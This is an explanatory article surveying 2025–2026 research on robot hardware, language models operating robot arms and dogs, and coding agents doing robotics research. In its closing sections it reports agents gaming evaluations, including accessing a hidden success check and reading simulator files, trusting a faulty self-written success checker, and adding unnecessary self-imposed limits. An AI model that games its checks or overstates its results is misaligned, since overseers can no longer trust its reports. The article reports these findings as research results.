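Cotra leans towards thinking that software holds robots back more than hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands of humanoids that aren't very useful. She accepts that roboticists disagree about how good the hardware is, and asks whether someone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the world lacks good hands because they aren't yet profitable, and it could have them soon after better software made them worth buying.

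Teleoperated demonstrations fit her view, since a robot that can pour drinks under human control has good enough hardware for that task. One reader of Inference Magazine remembered a video, probably at least ten years old, in which a teleoperated robot folded sheets and cleared a table. This recollection is weak evidence, but training by teleoperation supports the same point, because a person has to do each task with the robot before the policy can imitate it. A failed demonstration is harder to interpret, because an operator who can't feel what the robot's fingers touch may fail at a task that a better policy could do with the same hand.

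Experience in warehouses also favours Cotra's view. On Physical Intelligence's website, a customer that uses robots to pack orders reports that each new model from π0 to π0.6 made the robots faster and more reliable. Remote operators still step in, though less often.

### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025 Holson, who works with Brooks, devised a test that is relevant to all these explanations. His "Humanoid Olympic Games" consisted of 15 chores, with a bronze, silver and gold chore in each of five events. He chose chores that he thought would require progress in force sensing, touch, finger control or precision. The robot had to work autonomously, be shown in an uncut video played at normal speed, and take no more than ten times as long as he did.

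Physical Intelligence published its results in December.

| Event | Hardest chore completed | What prevented a gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | Pull open a self-closing door and go through (gold) | |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out (silver) | The gripper was too wide for a shirt sleeve |
| Tools | Unlock a lock with a key (gold) | |
| Fingertips | Pick up mock dog mess with a bag (silver) | The gripper couldn't peel an orange without a tool |
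| Wet work | Wash a greasy pan (gold) | |

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that the robot completed 11 of the 15 chores. The company's own post describes ten, plus peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool and the company doesn't count. The company also made the key task easier by having the robot pick its key up from a table, whereas Holson's rules called for someone to drop a keyring into the robot's hand.

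The company got these results by adapting a model based on π0.6, with less than nine hours of new data for most chores. In that test, its robots succeeded 52 percent of the time and got 72 percent of the way through a task, on average. The company says it didn't do everything it could to make them reliable.

None of the robots had force sensors, which Holson had assumed a robot would need to insert a key or spread peanut butter. But a camera on the wrist shows how the rubber fingers and the object deform, and the policy can infer the force from that. When the robot makes a sandwich, for example, the camera shows the knife bending and crushing the bread. More demonstrations apparently made up for the missing sense of touch.

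This weakens Brooks's argument, because he had used two of Holson's chores to illustrate how far robots were from human dexterity. Within months a robot had done one of them, cleaning peanut butter off its own gripper, though it couldn't do the other, hanging a dress shirt.

Physical Intelligence also trained a comparison model on images and text, with no earlier training on robots. After the same kind of adaptation, it completed none of the chores and got only 9 percent of the way through on average. The robot's body can't explain this difference. For these chores, the limit was robot data. A model that had already learned from many other robot tasks could pick up a new one quickly, but knowledge from the internet and a few hours of practice were not enough on their own.

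Holson had expected the hardest chores to take a year or more. The speed of the results led him to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six. He told Scientific American that reliability and safety are the biggest remaining obstacles, because the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He pointed out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

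Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes about ten times as much data. If a robot learns a chore in one setting from nine hours of recordings, three such steps would take

9 × 10³ = 9,000 hours,

or slightly more than a year of continuous recording. That is as much as the largest dataset Goldberg knew of, for a single chore. Sharing data between tasks should reduce the total, but by how much is uncertain.

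### Which explanation fits which job?

A shortage of data best explains the failures in laundry, tidying, wiping and parcel sorting. The cameras capture most of what matters, and small errors in handling the objects do little harm. The same robot also succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, so its hardware must be capable of the work. Better AI would help soonest with these jobs, especially if it could learn from fewer examples.

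Hardware is the limit when a robot's hand is the wrong shape or too weak. Physical Intelligence's gripper could not fit into a shirt sleeve, and no software update would have fixed that. The problem may be easy to solve, since the company plans to change the gripper in its next design. Peeling an orange without tools is harder because it requires fingertips that are both strong and precise.

Brooks's argument is most convincing for work that a camera can't see, such as connecting cables inside a PC case or loosening a bolt behind a pipe. A blocked view doesn't always stop a robot. Harvey notes that the dog bag covers the wrist cameras when they are needed most, yet the robot sometimes completed the task. But a robot that works mostly by feel would need better sensors and recordings from them, and better AI could not supply either without physical work.

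Wear and battery life matter most in jobs that go on for years without human help, such as the repairs a self-sufficient AI would need. Those repairs also involve many hidden parts and tight bolts. Unless engineers redesign the equipment, better software will probably produce robots that can fold an unfamiliar family's laundry well before robots that can keep a power station running.

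## Can general-purpose AI models operate robots?

Engineers trained Helix, π0.7 and the other models described so far specifically to move robots. The general-purpose language models behind chatbots have had little such training, but they might not need it. The reader who replied to Inference Magazine expected a sufficiently advanced AI system to steer robots directly, as people learn to do within hours, without first inventing better policies. The reader added that if AI systems turned out no better at this than people, the process that produced them was "not a true intelligence explosion".

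In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra points out that if AI became good enough to operate today's robot bodies, many of them might already be built. The shift to AI-operated robots would then be sudden.

### What the argument assumes

People need only hours of practice to operate a robot because they have spent their whole lives moving things with their own hands. An AI system would need similar experience or some substitute for it. It would also have to react in time. A person who sees a cup tipping corrects the grip in a fraction of a second, whereas a large language model may take several seconds to produce its next command. The system would have to judge from camera images where objects are and which way they face. The robot's body would also have to be good enough for the job, because even a skilled operator can't lift a heavy box with a weak gripper.

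The reader defended the assumption about bodies only tentatively. After a brief look at teleoperated robots, the reader had the impression that these are more capable, cheaper and easier to mass-produce than the rest of the robot industry would suggest. But few employers hire people to do a whole job by steering a robot from home, even though plenty of people would do it for low pay and already have all the intelligence the argument requires. That may be partly because remote operators see poorly and can't feel what the robot touches, but an AI system would depend on the same cameras and sensors.

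The argument is about AI systems far more capable than today's, so failures by current models can't refute it. Tests can still show which of its assumptions already hold, and whether the others come closer to holding as models improve.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

In August 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes how each team spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The teams first used the manufacturer's handheld controller, then had to steer the robot with their own program, and finally had to make it fetch the ball autonomously.

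The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and reading the sensors. The team without Claude believed incorrect information online, gave up on the easiest way to connect, and needed a hint from the organisers. It wrote a steering program faster, but its program showed the operator only occasional still images, while the program from the team with Claude showed live video. Neither robot could bring the ball back on its own.

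Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, could not do the tasks without people, because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot. Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) tried again with Claude Opus 4.7 in *Project Fetch*. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Over three trials, Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics in the meantime.

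Most of this was software work, such as connecting to a camera or writing a program to recognise the ball. Opus 4.7 did much worse at moving the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the start, but couldn't control it well enough to get it there. People with the handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next nudge.

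That comparison is a little unfair because Opus 4.7 was writing a program to fetch the ball, while the people were steering the robot live. The human volunteers who tried to write such a program also failed. A researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded, so the robot was capable of the task.

### From motor commands to supervision

The result of such a test depends heavily on what the model has to control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve language models from five companies several ways of controlling the same robots. Most trials were in simulation, with a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm.

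The most direct way is for the model to choose every motor command. A legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to stay upright, and language models produce only 0.2 to 0.4 a second even when they don't stop to reason. They would have to become between

83 / 0.4 ≈ 200 and 83 / 0.2 ≈ 400

times faster. To find out what a fast enough model might do, the researchers paused the simulation while the model worked out each command. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the four-legged robot balanced but not make it stand up. No model ever got the humanoid off the floor.

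An arm bolted to a table stays still while the model works, so the researchers didn't pause the simulation. The model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper, and replied with the gripper's next movement. The tasks were simple kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on the stove. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 trials (5.5 percent), and several others never succeeded.

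Weak hardware can't explain this, because a robot policy called MolmoAct did far better with the same simulated arm. The models seem to have struggled mainly with judging where objects were. In a further test, the researchers gave them a cursor that they could move over the gripper camera's image to learn which object was under it and how far away that object was. The cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6 to 32 percent. Images coloured to show depth barely helped, although they contain similar information, apparently because the models needed a single exact distance more than another image.

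A model can avoid the speed problem by writing a program that controls the robot and then runs without it. Mythos Preview and two of the Opus models wrote programs that balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to show stable balance. Only a few models did so on the first attempt. But such programs can respond only to situations the model wrote them to handle.

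The models could also train a neural network to control the robot by trial and error. They designed the reward and the network, then trained the network in simulation for up to four hours. Running many such experiments is more like a researcher's job than an operator's. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots, but the humanoid still couldn't stand up. On simple problems such as balancing a pendulum, nearly all the models did better by writing a program than by training a network.

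The models did best when they supervised a policy that someone else had trained. On the four-legged robot, such a policy moved the legs, and the language model only set the walking speed and direction. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks. The models could find and approach a marked table, but failed when they had to remember the layout of a place or plan a long route without looking.

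On the arm, MolmoAct proposed each movement and the language model could accept, edit or replace it. The models succeeded far more often this way than when they moved the arm themselves, but every model did worse than MolmoAct alone because it overrode too many good suggestions. Supervision helped more on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete by itself. Mythos Preview solved a significant portion of those, though there were only 36 trials.

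A few trials with a real four-legged robot produced similar failures. No model could complete one lap of an office corridor by sight. Opus 4.6 detected a small bin but wrongly judged it to be safely off to the left, and steered the robot into it. The robot dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target, a table, reflected in a glass door and steered the robot at speed towards the door.

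On simple control problems, newer Claude models usually began no better than older ones but improved more from one attempt to the next. In one test, the model had to plan a whole route down an L-shaped hallway in advance. Mythos Preview did well after a single practice run, but on a longer course neither it nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. When the researchers deleted most of a model's record of its earlier actions in an arm trial, its success rate usually changed little. These results show little sign that the models developed the sense of how a robot handles that a person gets from steering one for an afternoon.

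### Newer models on real arms

Phillip Isola of MIT, in *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), lists the reasons researchers used to give for not letting language models fully control a robot. The models were too slow, had poor spatial intelligence, and understood too little about physical cause and effect. Isola thinks these limitations are "starting to melt away".

The best evidence that general-purpose AI models can operate robots comes from *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers connected GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to a real robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, without training it on the tasks. Astra repeatedly requests a camera image, writes a short program to calculate where an object is, sends the gripper a target position, and checks the result. Separate control software turns each target into joint movements, so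 Astra doesn't have to send 83 commands a second itself.

| Task | Successes | Average minutes | Average cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble eight parts into four pairs | 8 of 10 | 37.2 | $16.62 |
| Build a pyramid of blocks | 10 of 10 | 21.6 | $11.69 |
| Build two towers | 10 of 10 | 20.6 | $9.92 |
| Build a six-block tower | 9 of 10 | 28.2 | $14.93 |
| Turn six dice to a chosen number | 10 of 10 | 37.9 | $21.07 |
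| Throw an object at a target | 9 of 10 | 11.1 | $8.24 |
| Fold a towel, one end after the other | 5 of 5 | 50.8 | $24.14 |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | 3 of 5 | 21.4 | $7.46 |

The times and costs are for successful trials only. Altogether, Astra succeeded in 64 of 70 trials. Some parts in the assembly task fit together with less than a millimetre of clearance on each side, so the task required precise movement.

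Much of the success came from Astra looking again after each movement. Jia and colleagues compared their method with ASPIRE, in which the same model writes and refines a program beforehand and the robot then runs it unchanged. ASPIRE's program built the pyramid in all 25 simulated trials but in only 1 of 10 trials on the real robot. When Astra stayed in control, it built the pyramid every time. In one assembly trial, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. Astra picked it up again at a 15-degree tilt, set it down upright, and backed the gripper away to check that it stayed standing.

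Better language models explain only part of the jump from 5.5 percent to 64 out of 70. The tasks were different, and Astra also had calibrated cameras and measured distances, so it could calculate positions that Mythos Preview mostly had to estimate by eye. The cursor experiment suggests that this alone makes a large difference. The model also matters. With the same tools and an easier assembly task, Astra and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in all five trials, while GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none.

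The price of this flexibility is time. In the 51 minutes that Astra took to fold a towel one end at a time, DYNA's specialised robot would have folded about 30 napkins. Most of the delay comes from the model. In one assembly run of 48.6 minutes, planning and reasoning took up 68.2 percent of the time. If that had been instant, the run would still have lasted

48.6 × (1 − 0.682) ≈ 15.5 minutes.

Some of the delay is easy to remove. When the researchers let Astra send several movements at once, stopping only if something went wrong, the average assembly time fell from 37.2 to 7.6 minutes, and all five trials succeeded.

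*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off between success and speed. Language models practised on a real pair of robot arms for up to 12 hours per task. The five tasks included setting cups upright, stacking blocks and spelling a word with letters. In one version, the model wrote a program that then ran without it; in the other, the model controlled the arms live and could look at the scene before every command.

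Astra scored 41 percent with its fixed programs and 88 percent when it acted live. These scores include half a point for each partial success, and the stacking score depended on the height of the tower. Astra looked at about one image per arm movement, and in at least 9 of its 25 live trials it used a new image to detect and correct a mistake. But live trials took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes for fixed programs.

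Claude Fable 5.1 did no better acting live, scoring 66 percent compared with 70 percent for its fixed programs. It could have looked before every live command, but it issued 99 percent of its commands through scripts and looked at only one image per seven movements. Acting live evidently didn't help because the model rarely checked what its last movement had done.

Wang and colleagues tested only five live scenes per task, after one practice run for each model. One failed scene lowers the score for most tasks by 20 points and the overall score by 4. Astra's gain of 47 points is too large to come from one or two lucky scenes, but another practice run might have produced a noticeably different figure.

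### How good a pilot is a language model?

These results support the reader's central claim for tabletop work. With suitable cameras and control software, a general-purpose model can now do useful tasks with a robot arm it wasn't trained on. It needs no robot demonstrations of the task, although for some tasks Jia and colleagues showed Astra a video of a person doing it. By contrast, at the Robot Olympics of December 2025, a model trained only on images and text completed none of the chores, even after it was given some practice data. The two tests are not directly comparable, because that model had to produce the robot's movements itself, whereas Astra could write programs and leave the movements to a controller.

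The assumption about speed holds only for tasks in which the robot can pause. A model can think for 20 seconds before moving a block, but a slipping glass would fall in that time. Astra's throws show that a robot can make fast movements if the model plans them in advance and nothing unexpected happens. When something unexpected does happen, the robot needs a fast policy that can react without waiting for the language model.

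Somebody has to develop that policy, so some of the robotics research that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary is still needed. Much of that work is already done for walking, and leg-control policies are widely available for most commercial four-legged robots, but the work on hands is far from finished. An AI system produced by an intelligence explosion might run hundreds of times faster than today's models, or write the fast policy itself, but neither Astra nor Mythos Preview comes close to controlling a humanoid's joints in real time.

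Perception has improved faster. Older Claude models did better with a written description of a scene than with the image, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the description, so the newer models were getting something from the image that the description left out. Astra can also calculate positions from depth measurements, which a human operator looking at a screen can't easily do. This works best when the cameras can see the object and the measurements are good. None of these experiments tested whether a model could find a hidden object, such as a bolt behind a pipe.

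The experiments provide little evidence about dexterity, because the researchers chose jobs that a simple gripper can do. If Brooks is right that dexterity depends on touch, a better operator would still fail at many jobs until someone built a better hand. The robot's body limits what an AI operator can do, and no one knows how close a skilled person already gets to that limit. A good test would have people and models operate the same arm, through the same cameras, on the same tasks. The beach ball task came closest to this comparison, and people did better than the models.

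A model that operates robots slowly could still speed up robotics by producing training data. Jia and colleagues collected 5,658 successful runs by Astra in simulation and used them to train Qwen3.6, a much smaller open-weight model. Qwen3.6's success rate on new simulated tasks rose from 0.8 to 57.5 percent. Recordings from real robots might also help train fast policies, which would ease the data shortage Goldberg describes without paying thousands of people to demonstrate tasks such as folding towels.

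At current prices, though, people are cheaper. Based on the costs and times in the table, Astra costs between $21 and $45 for each hour it controls the robot, compared with $20 for a human operator in the earlier calculation, and a person would usually finish sooner. This could change quickly. Another model with public weights, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, ran on the researchers' own computers and packed four objects into a box in all five of its real-world trials. It took just under 10 minutes on average, compared with about 7 for Astra.

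## Can AI agents do robotics research?

A language model that is too slow to catch a slipping glass might still train a fast policy that catches it. Training such policies is a large part of robotics research. In 2026 several groups gave this work to coding agents, which are language models that write programs, run them, read the results and try again, mostly without a person approving each step.

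Improving a robot's policy means repeating four steps: reset the scene, run the policy, judge whether it succeeded, and change the policy or the training method. Resetting and judging are easy in simulation, because a program can reload the starting state and look up the position of every object. On a laboratory bench, somebody has to check closely whether a pin went into its hole, then pull the pin out before the robot can try again.

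Earlier systems worked mostly in simulation. In Eureka (2023), a language model wrote the reward function for a simulated robot, trained a policy with it and revised the reward based on the results. DrEureka (2024) used a language model to choose how much to vary the simulator's physics, so that the policy would still work on a real robot. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) points out that such systems made all their revisions in simulation and used real robots only at the end.

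### Eight robots and a box of pins

Researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, published ENPIRE in June 2026. It runs the whole loop on real robots. People help set up each task, and then the agents work unattended.

During set-up, people limit where the robot may move and record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts. The agent uses these recordings to write a program that tells success from failure. For inserting a pin into a hole, the program combined the camera's view of the pin with the gripper's height and the force on it. For threading a zip tie, one camera view could be misleading, so the agent used two. It got this check to run in under 150 milliseconds.

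The agent also writes a reset routine. For a task in which the robot plugs a graphics chip into a motherboard, the robot resets by finding the chip, pulling it out of its socket and carrying it to a parking spot. The routines usually return the scene to just before the hardest step, so the robot spends its time practising that step. People assess these programs and the agent corrects them. Once they are final, the agent can use them but not change them, so it can't raise its score by making the test easier.

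The agent then tries to improve the policy by itself. It reads research papers, edits the training code, runs the new policy on the robot and studies the logs and videos. In the pin task, the agents had to get 50 successes in a row. They tried training the policy by imitating demonstrations, by trial and error, and by combinations of the two. A few of their many ideas produced most of the progress. The best idea, which added 10.8 percentage points, was to keep the policy close to the demonstrated movements while it learned by trial and error. Later refinements, such as changing how much data the policy learned from at a time, added about one point each.

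The gripper made it safer to leave the robots unattended. It closes with limited force, so a badly aimed pin usually makes the robot stall instead of breaking something.

Xiao and colleagues report that agents can reach a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as inserting pins, cutting a zip tie and Push-T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a matching outline. But an attempt counts as a success if the robot manages the task within eight tries. If the tries were independent, each would need a success rate of only

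1 − 0.01^(1/8) ≈ 0.44.

A policy that fails more than half the time could therefore score 99 percent. The real tries aren't independent, because the robot sees its last failure and can adjust, so the true success rate on a first try could be higher or lower. Counting retries is reasonable for pins, since a robot that misses the hole can try again, but it would be misleading for a job in which the first mistake ruins the part.

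The paper's most informative result is a comparison between simulation and reality. Three agents, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote programs for Push-T. All three solved it in simulation, two in about two hours and the third in about four, but only one solved it on the real robot. The simulator's physics is consistent, so an agent can tell whether a change helped. In the real setup, friction and the block's movement vary between trials, so a good change can look bad by chance.

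More robots made the research faster. With eight stations, each with its own agent, the time needed fell from about five hours to two for Push-T, and from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes for pins. The agents shared code through Git, a standard tool for software teams, and copied one another's successful ideas.

As the fleet grew in the pin task, the agents also spent more time summarising each other's work, so each robot spent a smaller share of its time running experiments. The agents' use of tokens, the fragments of text by which companies charge for language models, rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots up to four, and then much faster.

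### Practising in simulation

An agent that stays in simulation avoids physical lab work but still has plenty of research to do. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes how Claude trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground, running more than 70 experiments in fourteen rounds. A person set the broad direction, for example by telling Claude to consult published code for similar robots. Claude chose the details, started the runs, stopped the bad ones and decided what to try next.

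Much of the work was troubleshooting. The simulator kept freezing, and Claude tested several explanations before finding that it froze on terrain with boxes and stairs. Claude then switched to smoother ground and copied four parts of the reward from published code. The robot's error in following a commanded speed fell from 0.38 in the third round to 0.263 in the twelfth, and it completed 97 percent of its runs without falling. Two more rounds brought no improvement.

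Claude also had to avoid being misled by its own scores. One late run had a higher reward than any before it, but only because Claude had given more weight to some parts of the scoring formula, and the robot followed commands slightly worse.

This closely resembles a month of work by a junior researcher. But the policy improved on terrain without boxes or stairs, and someone who needs a robot for a building site might not accept that solution. Khandelwal and Gupta also didn't test anything on a physical robot, which is where two of ENPIRE's three agents failed.

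*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to save time on the real robot. Its agent builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph, using ready-made shapes. It then invents tasks, looks for weaknesses in its collection of control programs and repairs them. After that, it gets five trials on the real robot, which take about ten minutes in total.

After each real trial, the agent runs the same program in the simulator. If the simulated robot behaves differently, the agent corrects the simulator until it reproduces what went wrong. The agent then tries several repairs in simulation and picks one for the next real trial.

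The finished programs moved four plates into a box in 10 of 10 trials, folded a towel in 8 of 10, and scanned and packed two objects in 8 of 10. No other method Hu and colleagues tested succeeded in more than 3 of the 30 trials. One of those methods was their reconstruction of ENPIRE, which they limited to the same five practice trials, whereas the original ran for hours. The comparison shows that SimEX makes much better use of scarce robot time, but it doesn't show whether SimEX would also do better if robot time were plentiful.

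A further experiment suggests that both simulated testing and earlier exploration contribute to SimEX's advantage. To run many more trials, the researchers replaced the real robot with a second simulator that had different physics. SimEX succeeded in 85 percent of trials on seven barcode-scanning tasks. Its success rate was 58 percent without simulated tests between the "real" trials, and only 24 percent without the earlier period of exploration.

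This result is relevant to the sim-to-real gap. The towel simulator was crude, yet the programs worked on a real towel after a few corrections. Hu and colleagues think a rough simulator is enough because the agent uses it to learn procedures, such as which side of a plate to grasp, rather than to train a network tuned to the simulator's exact physics. If that holds for other tasks, automated researchers could do much of their work without waiting for better simulators. So far the evidence comes from three kinds of task on one type of robot.

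### Learning or just trying again?

An agent that starts every task afresh doesn't get better at fixing robot programs with experience, as a human engineer does. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, give their agent a library where it keeps repairs that worked. The system records the inputs and actions of each step of a program, so the agent can trace a failure to its cause. In one simulated task, a robot found a radio on a table but couldn't drive up to it. The agent found from the log that the program had been choosing stopping points too close to the table's edge, which the collision-avoidance software rejected. It made the robot try approaching from other directions, and saved this as a general method for objects near obstacles. A repair enters the library only after a second agent has used it successfully.

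ASPIRE succeeded 31 percent of the time on long simulated tasks it had never practised, compared with 4 percent for an earlier system that could retry during the test. With a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, it averaged 99 percent success on 80 shorter tasks that it could practise. Some skills it learned in simulation also reduced the work of programming a different, real robot. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra learned to solve a Rubik's Cube with two real robot arms.

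However, an agent's success rate can rise without any learning, simply because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. SEAR (Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which also compared live control with fixed programs, tries to separate learning from luck. It covers 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones, seven language models, and more than four years of combined running time.

To test for luck, Wang and colleagues compared one long session with the best of three fresh attempts, each a third as long. They ran the agents with and without a library, and repeated most simulated experiments three times. A separate judge graded each finished program on starting positions the agent had never seen.

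Long sessions helped only when the task was hard for the model. On RoboLab, the hardest set of simulated tasks, Kimi K3 typically needed 88 minutes for its first success. It scored 30.1 percent with one two-hour session and 6.4 percent with three 40-minute attempts, most of which ended before it submitted anything. GPT-5.6 Sol typically needed 21 minutes for its first success, and did slightly better with three short attempts than with one long one.

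A library could help or hurt, depending on what was in it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9 percent on RoboLab with no library, 42.4 percent with its own, 55.7 percent with Kimi K3's, and 60.6 percent with Claude Opus 5's. GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly saved recipes for locating particular objects, and it kept reusing measurements from old scenes in new ones where they no longer applied. Kimi K3 had saved more general routines for gripping things. One model can therefore pass useful experience to another as ordinary code and notes, without retraining.

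Across all the models and simulated tasks, libraries helped most when a model already succeeded some of the time. They raised the success rate by an average of 12 points when the rate without a library was between 30 and 80 percent. Above 80 percent, the average gain was 0.9 points because there was little room to improve. Below 30 percent, it was 3 points because weak models rarely reused what they had saved.

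### Agents that mark their own work

The experience that agents save can include mistakes. In one set of experiments, Wang and colleagues gave agents neither instructions nor a judge, so the agents had to invent tasks and decide whether they had succeeded. One Opus 5 run wrote a checking program based on 16 attempts. The three failures among them involved no movement, so they were a poor guide to what failure usually looks like. The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, and 91 percent of those results were wrong. Because the robot stopped as soon as the program reported success, it seldom tried again. The agent had recorded the program's verdict as a fact, and every later session relied on it. This run scored 4.6 percent overall, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

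Agents also found ways around the evaluation. On most RoboLab runs, Opus 5 read the exact shapes of objects from the simulator's files. The rules allowed this, but a real robot can't look up the shape of a cup it has never seen. In a pilot experiment, the researchers tried to hide the simulator's success check, but Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each found another way to access it within one session.

When an agent resets a real robot's scene itself, it can be misled about how well the robot performs, even if it doesn't cheat. In SEAR's physical experiments, the agent had to learn to undo each task, for instance by taking a banana back out of a bowl. On most tasks, practice stopped after ten successes in a row, a target that six runs reached. When a person then set up ten new scenes, only one of the six runs succeeded in all ten, and two succeeded in only four.

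The agents had been practising on easy cases. Only 10 of the 64 Push-T starting positions that Opus 5 created required turning the block more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 that the person set up. Another agent scrambled letters for a spelling task but never put one near the limit of the robot's reach.

The agents also drew lasting conclusions from single accidents. Fable 5.1 decided that its gripper could not reach beyond 49 centimetres, although tilting it by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 56. The researchers reviewed all 116 failed or partly failed trials in the final tests of the fixed programs and found that in 87 of them, the robot had stopped because of a limit, rule or movement that the agent had chosen itself. Most of these limits were unnecessary, and an agent might easily remove them by retesting its old rules.

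Wang and colleagues measured in simulation how success falls as tasks become less familiar. Averaged over several sets of tasks, Opus 5's programs succeeded 87.8 percent of the time from new starting positions and 59.7 percent when the scene changed or the hardware developed a fault. On new tasks, after the agent had explored the scenes without instructions, the success rate was 33.3 percent. In a different simulator, it was 28.7 percent.

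A good judge can also help an agent see what to try. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Jiaming Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 123 rounds in which an agent tried to improve a robot system. Four parts of the system could be changed by agents or by learning from logs, but only people could change the part that judged and remembered results. After people corrected the judge to report when no camera could see the target, the agent changed its approach. It asked for a tool to choose better viewpoints, found a fault in the planning software and built a skill for looking around. However, Wang and colleagues report that the 123 rounds did not solve any of the target tasks.

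### Training the robot's own model

Most of these agents improved ordinary programs, but in the part of SEAR that Wang and colleagues call auto-research, Opus 5 trained a neural network. It recorded successful attempts by its own programs and fine-tuned π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model, on the recordings. Opus 5 decided what data to collect, how to train the model and what to change next.

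| Set of simulated tasks | Opus 5's programs | The model it trained |
|---|---|---|
| robosuite (7 tasks) | 97.1% | 61.0% |
| LIBERO (40 tasks) | 94.4% | 94.0% |
| LIBERO-PRO (160 tasks) | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| RoboLab (105 tasks) | 68.0% | 47.2% |

The trained model nearly matched the programs on two sets of tasks and did much worse on the others. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to data. RoboLab's simulator is slow, so it yielded only about a seventh as many recordings per hour as LIBERO's. The model succeeded 20.8 percent of the time on RoboLab tasks with fewer than 50 successful recordings, and 94 percent of the time on those with 300 or more. An automated researcher faces the same shortage of data as a human one, even when it generates the data itself.

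The model also did better than its teacher on only 15 of 305 tasks, and worse on 126. If nobody can yet write a program for a task, this method produces few examples to learn from.

But the trained model did clearly better when the researchers moved the camera. It still succeeded 69 percent of the time, while the programs' success rate fell to 9 percent because they calculated positions from where the camera used to be.

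Opus 5 was careless about checking the robot's behavior, which a human roboticist would normally want to watch. In 30 of the 40 training sessions that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent never looked at a recording of the robot using its new policy. It mostly checked the training process, whereas agents that wrote programs looked at images in the great majority of sessions.

### Do better language models make better roboticists?

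If automated AI research produces better general-purpose models, those models should also do better robotics research. Current evidence supports this. Without a library, Opus 5 scored highest on every set of simulated tasks in SEAR. It was only one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index of AI ability but 15 points ahead on RoboLab. In SimEX's barcode tests, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67 to 82 percent with nothing else changed. The SEAR comparison is weaker evidence because the models used different coding tools and scores often varied a lot between repeated runs.

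It is less clear which abilities matter. *RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested eleven combinations of model and coding tool on 51 simulated tasks from a robotics engineer's job. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 clearly did best, especially at operating a robot or interpreting its sensors. The gaps were much smaller on tasks that involved training a policy, which is closest to ordinary machine learning. Ma and colleagues suggest that the two leaders are better at understanding what they see.

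Wang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In SEAR, a version of DeepSeek that could not view images beat Gemini 3.6 Flash on RoboLab, by 23.1 to 18.3 percent, although both had the same score on the general index. DeepSeek used separate software to find objects and measure their distance. Failed attempts usually went wrong at the grasp, and in 78 percent of the failures with a measurement, the gripper had closed on nothing. ENPIRE found something similar on an easier version of Push-T. The agent that could see images finished first, but an agent with no access to images finished before one that relied on another program to describe them.

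The two findings may be compatible. An agent that controls a robot live has to understand each new image, while one that writes a program can leave that to other software and focus on working out why the program failed. If so, automated researchers don't need human-like vision to be useful, as long as their tools can find the relevant objects.

Agents do need to notice when the equipment is wrong. SEAR's RoboLab set-up had a fault in the software that described the gripper's position, and the researchers had not told the agents about it. In the experiments without instructions, Opus 5 worked out the correction in all but one run. Gemini 3.6 Flash did not work it out in any run, and it solved almost nothing even after the researchers repaired the fault and ran it again.

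### What people still did

None of these studies automated the design of a physical robot. RLE-Bench comes closest, with tasks such as designing a wheeled base that lets three different arms reach every point on a shelf without tipping over. No model consistently made sound decisions, particularly when a choice had delayed or indirect physical effects. The tests also took place entirely in simulation, so they left out making the parts, assembling them and finding faults in the built robot, such as a cable that snags when a hand's thumb bends.

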